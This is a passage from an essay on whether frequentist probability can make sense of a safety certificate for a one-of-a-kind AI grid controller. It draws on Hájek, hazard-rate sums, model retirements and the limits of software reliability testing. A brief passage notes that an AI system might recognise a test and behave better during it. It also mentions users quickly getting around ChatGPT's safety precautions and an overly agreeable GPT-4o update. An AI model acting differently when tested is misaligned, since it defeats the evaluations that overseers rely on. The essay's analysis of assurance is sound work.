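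Hájek's eighth argument is about mixed sequences of this kind, whose trials have no stable feature in common. Such a sequence can have a limiting frequency even when no probability corresponds to it. Suppose we repeatedly recorded whether a coin landed heads, whether a day in Lisbon was wet and whether a particular chess player won, in that order. The share of successes might settle at 0.4, but 0.4 wouldn't be the probability of anything we had reason to care about.

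The certifier might answer that certified systems do have something in common, because the same inspectors examined them by the same methods. That is a fair answer if inspections limit the risk in a similar way for every kind of machine, but it's weaker if the inspectors understand pumps and signals well and have seen only one AI grid controller. In that case, the pumps' long record supports the certifier's reputation, and a regulator might trust the new certificate partly for that reason, but the record isn't a reason to think that the controller's own frequency is below one in a million.

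### Does any principle pick one set?

If the certifier could show that one set of repetitions was the right one, the figure would no longer depend on a choice. Similarity to next year on this grid gives the certifier a reason to exclude successive years after a disaster, or years of insulin pumps, but choosing between closer candidates requires knowing what causes the harm. Suppose the candidates are a retrained controller on the same grid and the same controller on a neighbouring country's grid. Keeping the same controller matters more if most serious harms come from flaws in training, and keeping the same grid matters more if they come from weak transmission lines. If we demand as much similarity as possible, we are left with only next year itself, a single trial whose frequency is 0 or 1.

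Causal relevance is a more promising criterion. The certifier could hold fixed every fact that affects the harm and is settled when the year begins, and let the rest vary. Those facts include any flaw in the model, even one nobody has discovered. To measure how dangerous the deployed controller is, the certifier would therefore imagine rerunning the year with that controller installed rather than training a new one each time.

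It doesn't remove every choice, since many settled facts affect the harm and the certifier won't know them all. One could demand a class so uniform that the frequency of harm is the same in every part of it as in the whole. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that this requirement covers every possible way of dividing up the data, so no finite amount of data and computation can find a class that meets it, or even confirm that a given class does. Von Mises's collectives have the same difficulty. A controller deployed once is a single individual, and the paper argues that statistical methods can't solve the reference class problem for one individual, although they can reduce it for systems that make many individual predictions at once.

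If the world is deterministic, causal relevance also picks out too many facts to hold fixed. The state of the atmosphere on the first day, for example, would be a settled fact that affects the year's storms. Holding every such fact fixed would make the reruns exact repetitions with a single outcome. The certifier must therefore describe the starting conditions less exactly, but the causes alone don't determine how much less.

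The purpose of the decision could help us choose the description. *The propensity theory* (2007) starts from the idea that probability matters because we make decisions, and that decisions concern single cases. It claims to solve the reference class problem by combining Judea Pearl's approach to causality with decision theory. The paper defends propensities, so a frequentist who borrows its solution still has to explain why the resulting number should be a frequency in imagined trials.

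For the grid, choosing the set of repetitions by purpose gives a sensible answer for each decision. A regulator approving a training procedure should count training runs, and one deciding whether to switch on this controller should count reruns with this controller. An insurer covering every installation should count copies, with their shared causes included. Someone choosing between certifiers should count certified systems. But a certificate usually has readers with different decisions to make. The developer in the flawed-model example could more or less satisfy the person approving the procedure but give the person switching on the controller a figure that is wrong by a factor of a thousand, whichever kind of model it is.

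Even for one reader with one decision, the reader's purpose doesn't fully determine how to describe the repetitions. The citizen who wants to know about next year needs to imagine reruns of that year, but still has to decide how often they include a severe ice storm. That frequency depends on which weather records the citizen uses, and wanting the right answer for next year doesn't help the citizen choose between them.

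## What becomes of the number when the system changes?

The developer changes the controller every month, and Hájek's twelfth argument against hypothetical frequentism is about trials that change in a similar way. His example is someone who repeatedly throws darts at a bull's-eye and gets better with practice. The throws are not independent and identically distributed, because they influence one another and don't all have the same probability of hitting.

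### A player who improves with practice

Suppose the player's chance of a hit on the nth throw is 0.5 − 0.4/n. The chance is 10 per cent on the first throw, 30 per cent on the second and 46 per cent on the tenth, and it approaches 50 per cent without reaching it. In an endless run the early throws make up a vanishing share of the total, so the share of hits tends to one half. A frequentist who counts all the throws together must therefore put the probability of a hit at one half, which is too high for every throw and five times too high for the first.

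A different problem arises when one throw affects later ones. Suppose a nervous player has an even chance of hitting with the first throw. A hit makes the player confident enough to hit 60 per cent of the time from then on, but after a miss the rate is only 40 per cent. Over an endless run, the share of hits will tend to 60 or 40 per cent, depending on the first throw. It will almost never settle at the even chance the player had at the start.

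The controller can change in both ways. Updates resemble practice, except that an update can also make the controller worse. If the controller stores a record of past faults and uses it in later decisions, its early experience affects its later behaviour, as the first throw does for the nervous player. Early events can also change what the developer does. A near miss in the first winter might lead the developer to add a permanent safeguard, and the frequency of serious harm would then be 0.5 in a million per year. Without the near miss, the developer would not add the safeguard, and the frequency would be 2 in a million per year. Whether the certificate is true would therefore depend on chance events in that first winter.

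People also adapt to the controller, whereas a dartboard normally stays still. Factories learn when the controller will pay them to reduce demand, and attackers learn which false sensor readings it accepts.

### Freezing the player

A frequentist can reply by imagining an endless run of throws by a player whose skill stays at its level on the tenth throw. The probability of a hit on the tenth throw is then the share of hits in that run. In the first example this gives the right answer, 46 per cent. For the controller, the certifier would imagine endless trials with the version installed on, say, 1 March.

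Each frozen trial should begin with the controller's memory as it stood on 1 March and let the controller write to it as usual. A controller that couldn't remember the last hour's demand would be a different and probably much worse controller. The version must not change during a trial, so a trial can last a month at most, while the certificate covers a year.

Hájek answers that the frequencies are then an "idle wheel". To describe the frozen run, the frequentist has to hold the player's ability fixed, and this ability is a propensity to hit the bull's-eye a certain share of the time. Fixing the ability also fixes the chance of a hit, so the endless run is only a way to picture that chance.

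This rejoinder is strongest if we can describe the player's skill only as "a 46 per cent ability", because the frequentist would then be using a probability to choose the trials that are supposed to define it. With software, the frequentist can more easily say what stays fixed without mentioning probabilities. The developer can store a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses, and run an exact copy years later. But Hájek can still ask why an endless run with those weights would have one limiting frequency and not another, and the answer will be about how the software works and how the grid responds to it. The propensity theorist gives the same answer without needing the endless run.

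In *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, Steeger defends freezing by treating it as stating the relevant conditions in the reference class. Hájek had objected in 1997 that this would make every probability conditional on some reference class, although science seems to be full of unconditional ones. Steeger replies that scientists usually leave the conditions out because every case they study meets them. A physicist who states a probability in ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't add that nothing is moving close to the speed of light, but the figure depends on that condition.

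That seems right, and Hájek himself later proposed treating every probability as conditional. But physicists can leave their conditions unstated because those conditions rarely change. The condition "with the version installed on 1 March" stops holding within a month, so a certificate that omits it will soon describe a controller that is no longer in use.

Steeger also argues that limiting frequencies are still useful, because they explain why probabilities approximately obey the usual rules. The certifier can use those rules to combine the risks of January and February, but has to study the controller to find out whether the risk in January is one in a million or one in a thousand.

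### What else has to stay fixed?

The same weights can behave differently with different settings. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the time that its model GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings. It unintentionally shortened the time at a third setting as well and didn't restore it until 4 February, so for 25 days anyone using that setting had a system that OpenAI had not meant to release. Later in January, OpenAI tried to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by revising its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's message.

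A grid controller would also have settings and instructions, and it would probably rely on other software, such as a weather forecasting service. If the service's owner replaces its forecasting model, the controller receives different forecasts and issues different commands, even though its own weights are the same. So the frozen trial must also fix the versions of this other software.

Attackers are harder to deal with. Suppose the March version has a flaw that attackers would need about three years to find. If the version never changes and the attackers keep learning, they find the flaw and can then black out the country repeatedly. With the withdrawal rule suspended, the share of harmful years could be close to one. If the attackers' knowledge is frozen as of 1 March, they never find the flaw, and attacks through it add nothing to the share. The lower figure is much nearer the truth for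 a version that the developer replaces within a month, but if the flaw survives every update, the higher one becomes relevant after a few years. The certificate's limits on cyberattacks would therefore have to cover what attackers know as well as the size of their attacks.

Other AI systems present the same difficulty. Companies might use them to trade electricity, and their developers would update them without asking the grid operator. Two trading systems that are harmless separately might, after one is updated, make demand swing faster than power stations can follow. A trial must fix the trading systems as well as the controller to measure the risk of the March grid, but its result is then of little use for estimating the risk in April, when the trading systems may have changed.

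As in choosing among the five sets of repetitions, the certifier has to separate what belongs to the system from what counts as chance, such as the weather. People don't fit neatly into either category. *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) quotes the Ukrainian mathematicians Victor Ivanenko and Valery Labkovsky, who thought that ordinary statistical regularity breaks down where people act deliberately. One reason is that people change what they do in response to the system whose frequencies someone is trying to measure.

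However, Fröhlich and colleagues point out that conditions needn't stay constant, as long as they change in a way that lets the frequencies converge. If monthly updates keep the same mix of good and bad effects, the long-run share of harmful years may settle even though no two months are alike.

### How long does a version last?

A certifier who freezes one version still has to express its risk per year, and some AI models don't stay in use that long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains*, 2026). By September the company had announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, on 14 October, less than six months after its release (Business Today, *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*). OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6's arrival in ChatGPT on 7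 October but don't list GPT-5.5's removal that month, so they don't confirm that it happened on the planned day.

The retirement covered people who use the model through a ChatGPT plan. Developers who pay for access through OpenAI's programming interface could keep using it, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) listed no shutdown date for GPT-5.5 there. The older GPT-5 left ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after its release, but its August 2025 version stayed available to developers until a shutdown planned for December 2026, sixteen months after release. A customer who chooses a fixed version can therefore sometimes keep it for more than a year.

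OpenAI's models have short lifetimes for a commercial reason. When the company scheduled GPT-5.6's removal from ChatGPT for 23 December, it explained that it generally retires models that are "two generations back", which frees computing power for newer ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports this explanation and the complaints of users who preferred the old model. A grid operator would have good reasons to insist on a long-lived version, and more power to do so than a ChatGPT subscriber has.

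A model can change while keeping its name. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, about a month after GPT-5.5's release, to improve the style and quality of its answers. When the company retired GPT-5.1 in March, existing ChatGPT conversations automatically continued on newer models. According to TecAdmin, developers with direct access instead get an error when they request a retired model. A grid operator who got an error would at least know that the certified version was gone, whereas one whose model was replaced automatically could keep relying on a certificate for a model that was no longer running.

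A yearly figure still has meaning for a version that lasts a month, just as a car can travel at 60 kilometres per hour for ten minutes. If a version has a risk of one in a million per year for a month, the chance that it causes a serious harm in that month is about one in 12 million. To find the risk for a whole year, the certifier has to add up the risks of all the versions used in that year.

### Adding up a changing risk

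The quantity to add up is the hazard rate, the probability of harm per unit of time at a given moment, given that no harm has occurred yet. It suits the withdrawal rule because it applies only while the controller is still in service.

Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t, measured in years, and let Q(t) be the probability that the controller has caused no serious harm by then. During a very short time dt, the chance of harm for a controller still in service is h(t) dt, so:

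Q(t + dt) = Q(t) × (1 − h(t) dt)

The controller is in service when the year begins, so Q(0) = 1. Multiplying all these small factors together over the year gives the probability that no harm occurs, and subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of harm:

P(harm within the year) = 1 − exp(−∫₀¹ h(t) dt)

The integral is the average hazard rate over the year, with each version weighted by how long it runs. When the integral is very small, the probability is almost equal to it.

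Suppose the hazard rate is 10⁻⁷ per year for eleven months, but an update with an undetected fault raises it to 10⁻⁵ for one month, until the next update removes the fault.

| Part of the year | Hazard rate, per year | Contribution to the yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven ordinary months | 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 in a million |
| The month after the faulty update | 10⁻⁵ | 0.83 in a million |
| Whole year | | 0.93 in a million |

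The year's total is about 9.3 × 10⁻⁷, so the certificate is correct. But for one month the hazard rate was ten times the certified figure, and that month contributed 90 per cent of the year's risk. Someone deciding that month whether to postpone maintenance on the backup power stations would want to know about the higher rate, which the yearly figure does not show.

The bound holds only because the developer removes the fault quickly. If removal took more than about 33 days, the yearly probability would exceed one in a million. In April 2025, OpenAI announced an update to its model GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable, and withdrew it four days later. If the controller's developer withdrew the faulty update as quickly, the yearly probability would be only about 0.2 in a million.

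But OpenAI could notice the problem because the model's excessive agreement appeared in ordinary conversations. The company also withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, within a week because automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. A rise in the hazard rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ would almost never produce a serious blackout within the month, so the grid operator can't rely on one to reveal the change. Monitoring would have to detect smaller signs, such as unusual voltages, but the fault might not cause any.

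The choice of twelve months also matters. Suppose the developer releases one faulty update in November and another the following March, and each fault lasts a month. Each calendar year contains one bad month and stays within the bound, but the twelve months starting in November contain both, and their total is about 1.75 in a million. The invented certificate would then be false, because it covers any twelve months that begin with the controller in service.

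At the start of the year, the certifier can't examine most of the versions the country will use, because the developer hasn't written them yet. The certificate covers them only through the agreed update procedure. Suppose this procedure produces faulty updates at random, in one month out of twelve on average, and the next update always removes the fault. The average yearly probability is again about 0.93 in a million. But about 26 per cent of years will have two or more faulty months, and in each of those years the total of the actual hazard rates will exceed the bound. So the figure can be correct for the procedure but too low for the versions the country actually gets, just as it can be for the flawed models that a training procedure sometimes produces.

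A certifier could make a stronger promise by requiring the hazard rate to stay below one in a million per year at all times. This implies the yearly bound and also protects the operator in every month. The controller with one faulty month would fail the requirement. But to make this promise, the certifier would have to check every update before it goes live, or know that the update procedure never lets a bad one through.

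The hazard rate lets us calculate risk for a system that changes, but it's awkward for a frequentist because it is defined at a moment, and harms can only be counted over a period. The frequentist could imagine infinitely many copies of the situation at noon on 1 March, count the share that have a serious harm in the next hour, divide by the length of the hour, and repeat this for shorter and shorter periods. This repeats the freezing reply for every moment of the year, and Hájek's rejoinder applies each time.

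### When the frequency never settles

Fröhlich and colleagues prefer to avoid such momentary probabilities because they think that letting a probability vary over time raises the question of what it means. Their strictly frequentist theory starts from a sequence of outcomes, as von Mises's did, and doesn't assume that an underlying probability produced them. It drops his requirement that the frequencies converge.

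They argue that convergence is accepted on faith, because no finite record can refute it. They also cite experiments, collected by the researcher Gorban, in which frequencies kept fluctuating over very long periods. They suggest that if convergence is an idealisation of roughly stable frequencies, divergence can be an idealisation of unstable ones.

Their theory replaces the limit with cluster points. A cluster point is a value that the running frequency keeps coming arbitrarily close to, however long the sequence has already run. A frequency that converges has just one. If the frequency swings forever between two values, its lowest cluster point is the event's lower probability and its highest is the upper probability. Every sequence has at least one cluster point, which answers Hájek's objection that an endless run might have no limit and therefore no probability. The upper probability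 is the upper limit used earlier to interpret "at most" in the certificate.

Suppose the grid alternates between quiet and dangerous periods, each twice as long as the one before. In quiet periods, a serious harm occurs in one year in 10 million (10⁻⁷), and in dangerous periods, in one year in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). The first period lasts a billion years, which is long enough to count harms this rare.

| Period | Length, in billions of years | Harmful years in the period | Frequency since the start |
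|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 100 | 0.1 in a million |
| Dangerous | 2 | 20,000 | 6.7 in a million |
| Quiet | 4 | 400 | 2.9 in a million |
| Dangerous | 8 | 80,000 | 6.7 in a million |
| Quiet | 16 | 1,600 | 3.3 in a million |
| Dangerous | 32 | 320,000 | 6.7 in a million |

At the end of each dangerous period, two thirds of all the years so far have been dangerous, and by the end of each quiet period that share has fallen back towards one third. The frequency therefore swings forever between about 3.4 and 6.7 in a million, which are the lower and upper probabilities. The certificate is false because the upper probability is above one in a million.

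The frequency would settle without the doubling. If quiet and dangerous periods all had the same length, each new one would change the overall frequency less and less, and it would settle at about 5 in a million. The pattern of eleven ordinary months and one faulty one, repeated forever, settles at 0.93 in a million. So monthly updates don't by themselves stop a frequency from converging, even if some of them are very bad. To prevent convergence, the changes have to come more and more slowly, so that each new period is long enough to outweigh much of the earlier record.

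Upper and lower probabilities come from a theory of belief, and Fröhlich and colleagues show that the two approaches are compatible. In the statistician Peter Walley's version, the upper value is the lowest price at which someone would accept an uncertain loss, and the lower value is the highest price they would pay to get rid of one. Using the example's figures, an insurer who must pay £1 billion if a serious harm occurs in the year would want at least about £6,700 to take on the risk, but would pay another company no more than about £3,400 to take it away. With a single probability, the two prices would be the same.

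Fröhlich and colleagues also work in the opposite direction, starting with a given set of cluster points and constructing a sequence whose frequencies have them, provided there are finitely many basic outcomes. Someone who holds a range of probabilities as a matter of belief can therefore treat that range as a claim about an imagined sequence. But the certifier can't learn from this result which sequence belongs to the controller.

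The range between the lower and upper probabilities also doesn't limit the risk in a particular year. In the table, the frequency within a dangerous period is 10 in a million, above the upper probability of 6.7 in a million, because the upper probability averages over all the earlier years. A certificate that bounds the upper probability can therefore be true even though the controller is too dangerous for billions of years at a time. Suppose harms occurred in 1.4 of every million years during the dangerous periods and the quiet periods stayed the same. The upper probability would be about 0.97 in a million, so a certificate with a limit of one in a million would be correct, but an operator who started the year in a dangerous period would face a risk 40 per cent above that limit.

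## How have engineers given failure frequencies to one-of-a-kind software, and how small can they go?

Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft wanted failure probabilities for software long before anyone proposed certifying AI systems. A program doesn't wear out as a pump does. Its faults are there from the start, and every copy has the same ones, so it isn't obvious what a failure frequency would measure. Reliability engineers have answered by imagining either one program facing many different situations or many programs that the same developers could have written.

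### One program, many demands

In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini use the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Each emergency is a demand on the software, and a complete description of a demand covers the temperatures, pressures and flow rates for as long as it lasts. If the program mishandles a particular demand once, it will mishandle it every time. The uncertainty is about which demand comes next. Engineers describe it with a demand profile (or operational profile), which gives the probability of each possible demand. If F is the set of demands that the program gets wrong and Q(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, then:

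P(failure on the next demand) = Σ Q(x), over all x in F

A deterministic program can have a failure probability of one in a thousand. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain this probability the way a hypothetical frequentist would, as the proportion of failures in a "hypothetical infinitely large sequence of independently selected demands".

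This requires that the program and the profile stay the same and that failures can be recognised reliably. The demands must also be independent, which is a reasonable assumption for reactor emergencies because they are usually months apart.

A trained AI model can meet the first requirement if the developer freezes its weights and settings. It can still make some choices at random, since those are another source of chance. The requirement on the profile is harder to meet, because the grid controller's commands change the state of the grid, which then determines the controller's next inputs. The profile therefore depends partly on the controller. Attackers also search for demands in F, and will send more of them once they find any.

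Engineers can handle the feedback by making each demand longer, as do Littlewood and colleagues, who treat a whole emergency as one demand. For the grid controller, a single demand might have to last a year, because the water left in the reservoirs in October depends on commands from June. A tester can put reactor software through thousands of simulated emergencies, but the real grid provides only one such demand a year.

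### One program out of many

The other answer came from attempts to make software safer by writing it twice. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why multiplying two programs' failure rates can give the wrong rate for both failing together, even if the teams that wrote them never communicate. For example, if each program fails on one demand in a thousand, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one demand in a million, which may be wrong.

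They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that a development process could produce. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on demand x. Averaged over the demand profile, θ gives the failure probability of a randomly drawn program. Two programs drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their average probability of failing together is:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

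The variance is above zero whenever some demands are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of the programs fail on the hardest 1 per cent of demands, and none fail on the rest. On average, a program then fails on one demand in 1,000, and two programs fail together on one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million given by multiplying their separate failure rates. In the best-known experiment on this question, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

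Littlewood and Rushby apply the idea of a random draw to a single program. They consider the probability that it is perfect, meaning it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. They concede that this probability is harder to read as a frequency, since a given program either is perfect or isn't. They suggest treating the program as a random selection from the set of all programs, with the problem and the development process determining how likely each program is. The probability of imperfection is then the share of selections that have a dangerous fault.

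This probability is useful because, unlike the failure rates of two ordinary programs, it can be multiplied. Britain's Sizewell B reactor has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup, and either can shut the reactor down. Suppose the main system fails on a share p_A of demands and the backup has a probability p_B of being imperfect. A perfect backup never fails. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect one, that it fails whenever the main system does. But if we already know p_A, learning that the backup is imperfect tells us nothing about whether the main system will fail on the next demand. So:

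P(both fail on the next demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, the bound is one in 100,000. But assessors know neither number, and a single mistake, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, could spoil both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate probability for shared mistakes and suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value. The total then cannot fall below one in 100,000 per demand, however much either system improves. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect", in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

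A grid operator could copy this arrangement by adding a simple device that takes over when the AI controller makes a dangerous mistake. If the controller made such a mistake once in ten years, the device's probability of imperfection would have to be below one in 100,000 to meet the bound of one in a million per year, even assuming the controller and the device share no mistakes.

Treating a program as a random draw suits trained models better than handwritten software in one respect, because a developer can repeat a training run with new random settings, but a team can't write the same program again with no memory of the first attempt. However, perfection is much less plausible for a large neural network than for a simple backup system. Littlewood and Rushby would support a claim of perfection with a formal specification and a proof that the software satisfies it. Dalrymple and colleagues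 note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

A developer might instead point to a record of building good systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If we start with no opinion about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 good controllers in a row, this is 21/22, which leaves a 4.5 per cent chance that the next one is bad. This assumes we know that the first 20 were good, but we can't establish that from their service records if "good" means a harm frequency below one in a million per year.

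### Uncertainty about a frequency

The frequency of failure is unknown whichever population the certifier imagines. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick made this uncertainty part of the description of a risk. For each thing that could go wrong, the analyst states the damage it would do and how confident they are in each possible value of its frequency. Kaplan and Garrick define a frequency as the result of a repeated experiment, which may be only a thought experiment. They use "probability" only for the analyst's degree of confidence.

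Suppose the certifier is 99 per cent sure that the controller's yearly frequency of serious harm is one in 10 million. The remaining 1 per cent is for an undiscovered design error that would raise it to one in 10,000. The average is then:

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

The certifier is almost sure that the frequency is a tenth of the certified limit, but the overall probability of harm next year is slightly above the limit. Certifiers should therefore specify whether their figure limits the frequency, at a stated confidence level, or the overall probability. Littlewood and Rushby similarly distinguish "uncertainty in the world" from "uncertainty about the world", and average over the second kind to get one number.

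The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven objects to using this scheme for unique events. The analyst has to invent a population of similar situations, which Aven considers a fiction with no true frequency to be uncertain about. He would have the analyst state a degree of belief that the event will happen and describe the knowledge behind that judgment.

His objection is weaker for reactor software, because a tester can run a long series of realistic demands. It is much stronger for the controller, because the certifier chooses the mix of weather and attacks in the imagined years. In the example above, the certifier's main doubt is whether the actual software has a design error, which makes sense without any imagined years. The figures of one in 10 million and one in 10,000 do require those years, or some other account of what a yearly probability is. But the scheme does separate doubts that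 an inspection could remove from the hazards of the coming year, a difference that a single degree of belief can hide.

### Three million harmless years

The simplest evidence about an unknown frequency is a record without failures. Suppose the years are independent and each has the same probability p of serious harm. The probability of n harmless years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. Now rule out every value of p that would give such a clean record a probability below 5 per cent. The largest remaining value satisfies:

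e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so p = (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n

To bring the 95 per cent upper limit on p down to one in a million, the certifier needs about three million system-years without harm.

| Harmless system-years | 95 per cent upper limit on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |
| 2,000 | 0.15 per cent |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A controller could therefore run for ten years without harm even if it had a one-in-four chance of causing serious harm each year. Even 200 copies would need to run without harm for 15,000 years to reach the last row. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. Littlewood and colleagues likewise say that reactor software must handle about 4,600 demands without failure to support a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, and 46,000 to support one in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind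 for Sizewell B.

Hájek's point that a finite record is compatible with any limiting frequency still holds. The calculation avoids this problem by assuming that the years are independent and alike, and by allowing some risk of error.

Monthly updates make the problem much worse. There is no limit to how much a faulty repair can reduce a program's reliability, so Littlewood and colleagues describe the conservative approach as treating a repaired program as new and counting only its operation since the last repair. Under that approach, the controller never has more than a month of relevant experience. A month without serious harm rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates of serious harm above about 36 per year, or one every ten days.

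The phrase "95 per cent" also refers to imagined repetitions. It means that if p were at or above the stated limit, at most 5 per cent of repeated tests of this length would be free of harm. It doesn't mean that p has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit. Littlewood and Strigini find the repeated-test interpretation "rather contrived" because it relies on experiments that nobody performed. A certifier who uses it to support the controller's bound has to imagine repeated years to define the bound and repeated tests to interpret the confidence.

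They prefer the Bayesian approach, which starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at first, then after a time t₀ without failure, the probability of a further time t without failure is:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After ten harmless years, the controller would have only an even chance of another ten without harm. Most engineers would be more confident, but their extra confidence would come from what they know about the design, not from the ten years.

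### A million safe miles

The same calculation applies to the autonomous car that Dalrymple and colleagues imagine, whose million safe miles lead them to conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. With a constant failure rate of λ per million miles, the chance of such a record is e^(−λ):

| True number of failures per million miles | Chance of a million miles without failure |
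|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 per cent |
| 1 | 37 per cent |
| 2 | 14 per cent |
| 3 | 5 per cent |

At 95 per cent confidence, the record shows only that the car fails less than three times per million miles. Supporting the claimed limit with that confidence would take three million miles.

"Probably" can still be right. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, then after a million safe miles the probability that the rate is below one per million miles is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent. But the conclusion changes easily with the starting assumptions. Suppose nine in ten of the cars that reach this test fail twice per million miles and the rest fail once per two million miles. About two thirds of the cars that pass are still the worse kind, so a car that has driven a million safe miles probably has a failure rate above one per million miles.

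The inference also needs future miles to resemble the test miles. Dalrymple and colleagues state this assumption when they limit the conclusion to "the same operating domain". Suppose the car fails once every 10,000 miles in snow and never elsewhere. It could pass a test in a warm region and then fail ten times per million miles in a country where a tenth of the driving is in snow. The car's software and the behaviour of other drivers must also stay the same.

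AI systems raise two more problems that driving more test miles doesn't solve. The system might recognise a test and behave better during it. Dalrymple and colleagues think this would be hard to rule out by testing, because test inputs could differ from real ones in ways the system can detect. They also expect the use of powerful AI to create new situations, and say we should assume that conditions will change.

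### Where testing stops

Failure limits in aviation have long been too low for any test to confirm. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, which Littlewood and Strigini defend as a sensible target. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The grid controller's limit of one in a million per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, nearly nine times stricter than the airliner requirement.

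Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take for a system with a probability of failure of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure would be more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that a failure probability that changes over time would require even more testing, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission.

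They do allow one exception. A system that receives an input only once a month, and that a tester can check in a tenth of a second, would need just 16 days of testing on the same calculation. Few control systems are like that, and the grid controller, which issues about 32 commands a second, certainly isn't. (A fast simulator could get through three million years, but only with a model of the grid.)

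Learning from failures during development is faster, but not fast enough. Reliability growth models use the times between successive failures to predict how reliable a program will be after further repairs. Littlewood and Strigini show diminishing returns in data from one command and control system. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the new estimate. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving many that rarely cause any. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. If one fault like that in the grid controller caused serious harm whenever it appeared, the rate of harm would be 200 times the controller's certified limit.

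Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept requirements they can test or give up establishing the failure frequency by experiment, and found neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini thought that developers might achieve extremely high reliability without anyone knowing it until the product had been in use for a very long time. They didn't expect better statistical methods to help, because the problem is a lack of evidence.

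The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical requirements for software errors, because the available methods weren't trustworthy enough, and relied on good development practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so a plant that needs a lower figure must have other protection. Almost twenty years later, Littlewood and Rushby still put the practical limit of testing at about one in 10,000 per demand. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

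### Starting with a belief

If testing can't supply most of the confidence, the certifier has to get it elsewhere. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, examine how much a certifier can safely conclude from a partly stated belief. They consider a collection of possible starting beliefs and find the one that gives the lowest probability of future operation without failure. They treat failures as a Bernoulli process, in which every trial is independent and has the same failure probability. Their results apply to software in general, so they would also cover a trained model that met those conditions.

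To apply a simple version of the method to the grid controller, suppose the certifier is initially 90 per cent sure that it meets the bound, and has no view about how dangerous it would be otherwise. Ten harmless years then pass. To be safe, the certifier assumes that a bad controller has whatever yearly probability of harm gives the highest chance of serious harm over the next ten years. A very dangerous controller would almost certainly have failed already, and a nearly safe one would add little risk, so the worst value lies in between, at about 7 per cent per year. The chance of a serious harm in the next ten years is then about 2.6 per cent, whereas the certificate implies a chance below one in 100,000.

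Almost all of that 2.6 per cent comes from the initial 10 per cent doubt. To reduce the doubt's contribution to one in 100,000, the certifier would have to be about 99.996 per cent sure, before the controller had run for a single day, that it met the bound. Dalrymple and colleagues also think testing alone can't justify that much confidence in an advanced AI system, so they want to calculate the bound from a model of the world.

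## Do runs of the verifier's world model count as the repetitions?

A verifier can calculate a yearly probability far too low for testing to confirm, because it works with a model of the grid. Suppose the model contains only one route to a serious harm. One year in 25 has a severe ice storm, one such storm in 200 brings down two main transmission lines, and in one such emergency in 400 the controller cuts off the wrong region. Multiplying the three gives one serious harm in two million years. Engineers don't need millions of years of observation, because they can estimate each factor from weather records, tests of power lines and several thousand simulated emergencies.

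Dalrymple and colleagues mention fault trees, which combine the failure rates of parts in much the same way. When the parts are backups for one another, multiplying their failure rates assumes that they fail independently, an assumption that was wrong for software written twice.

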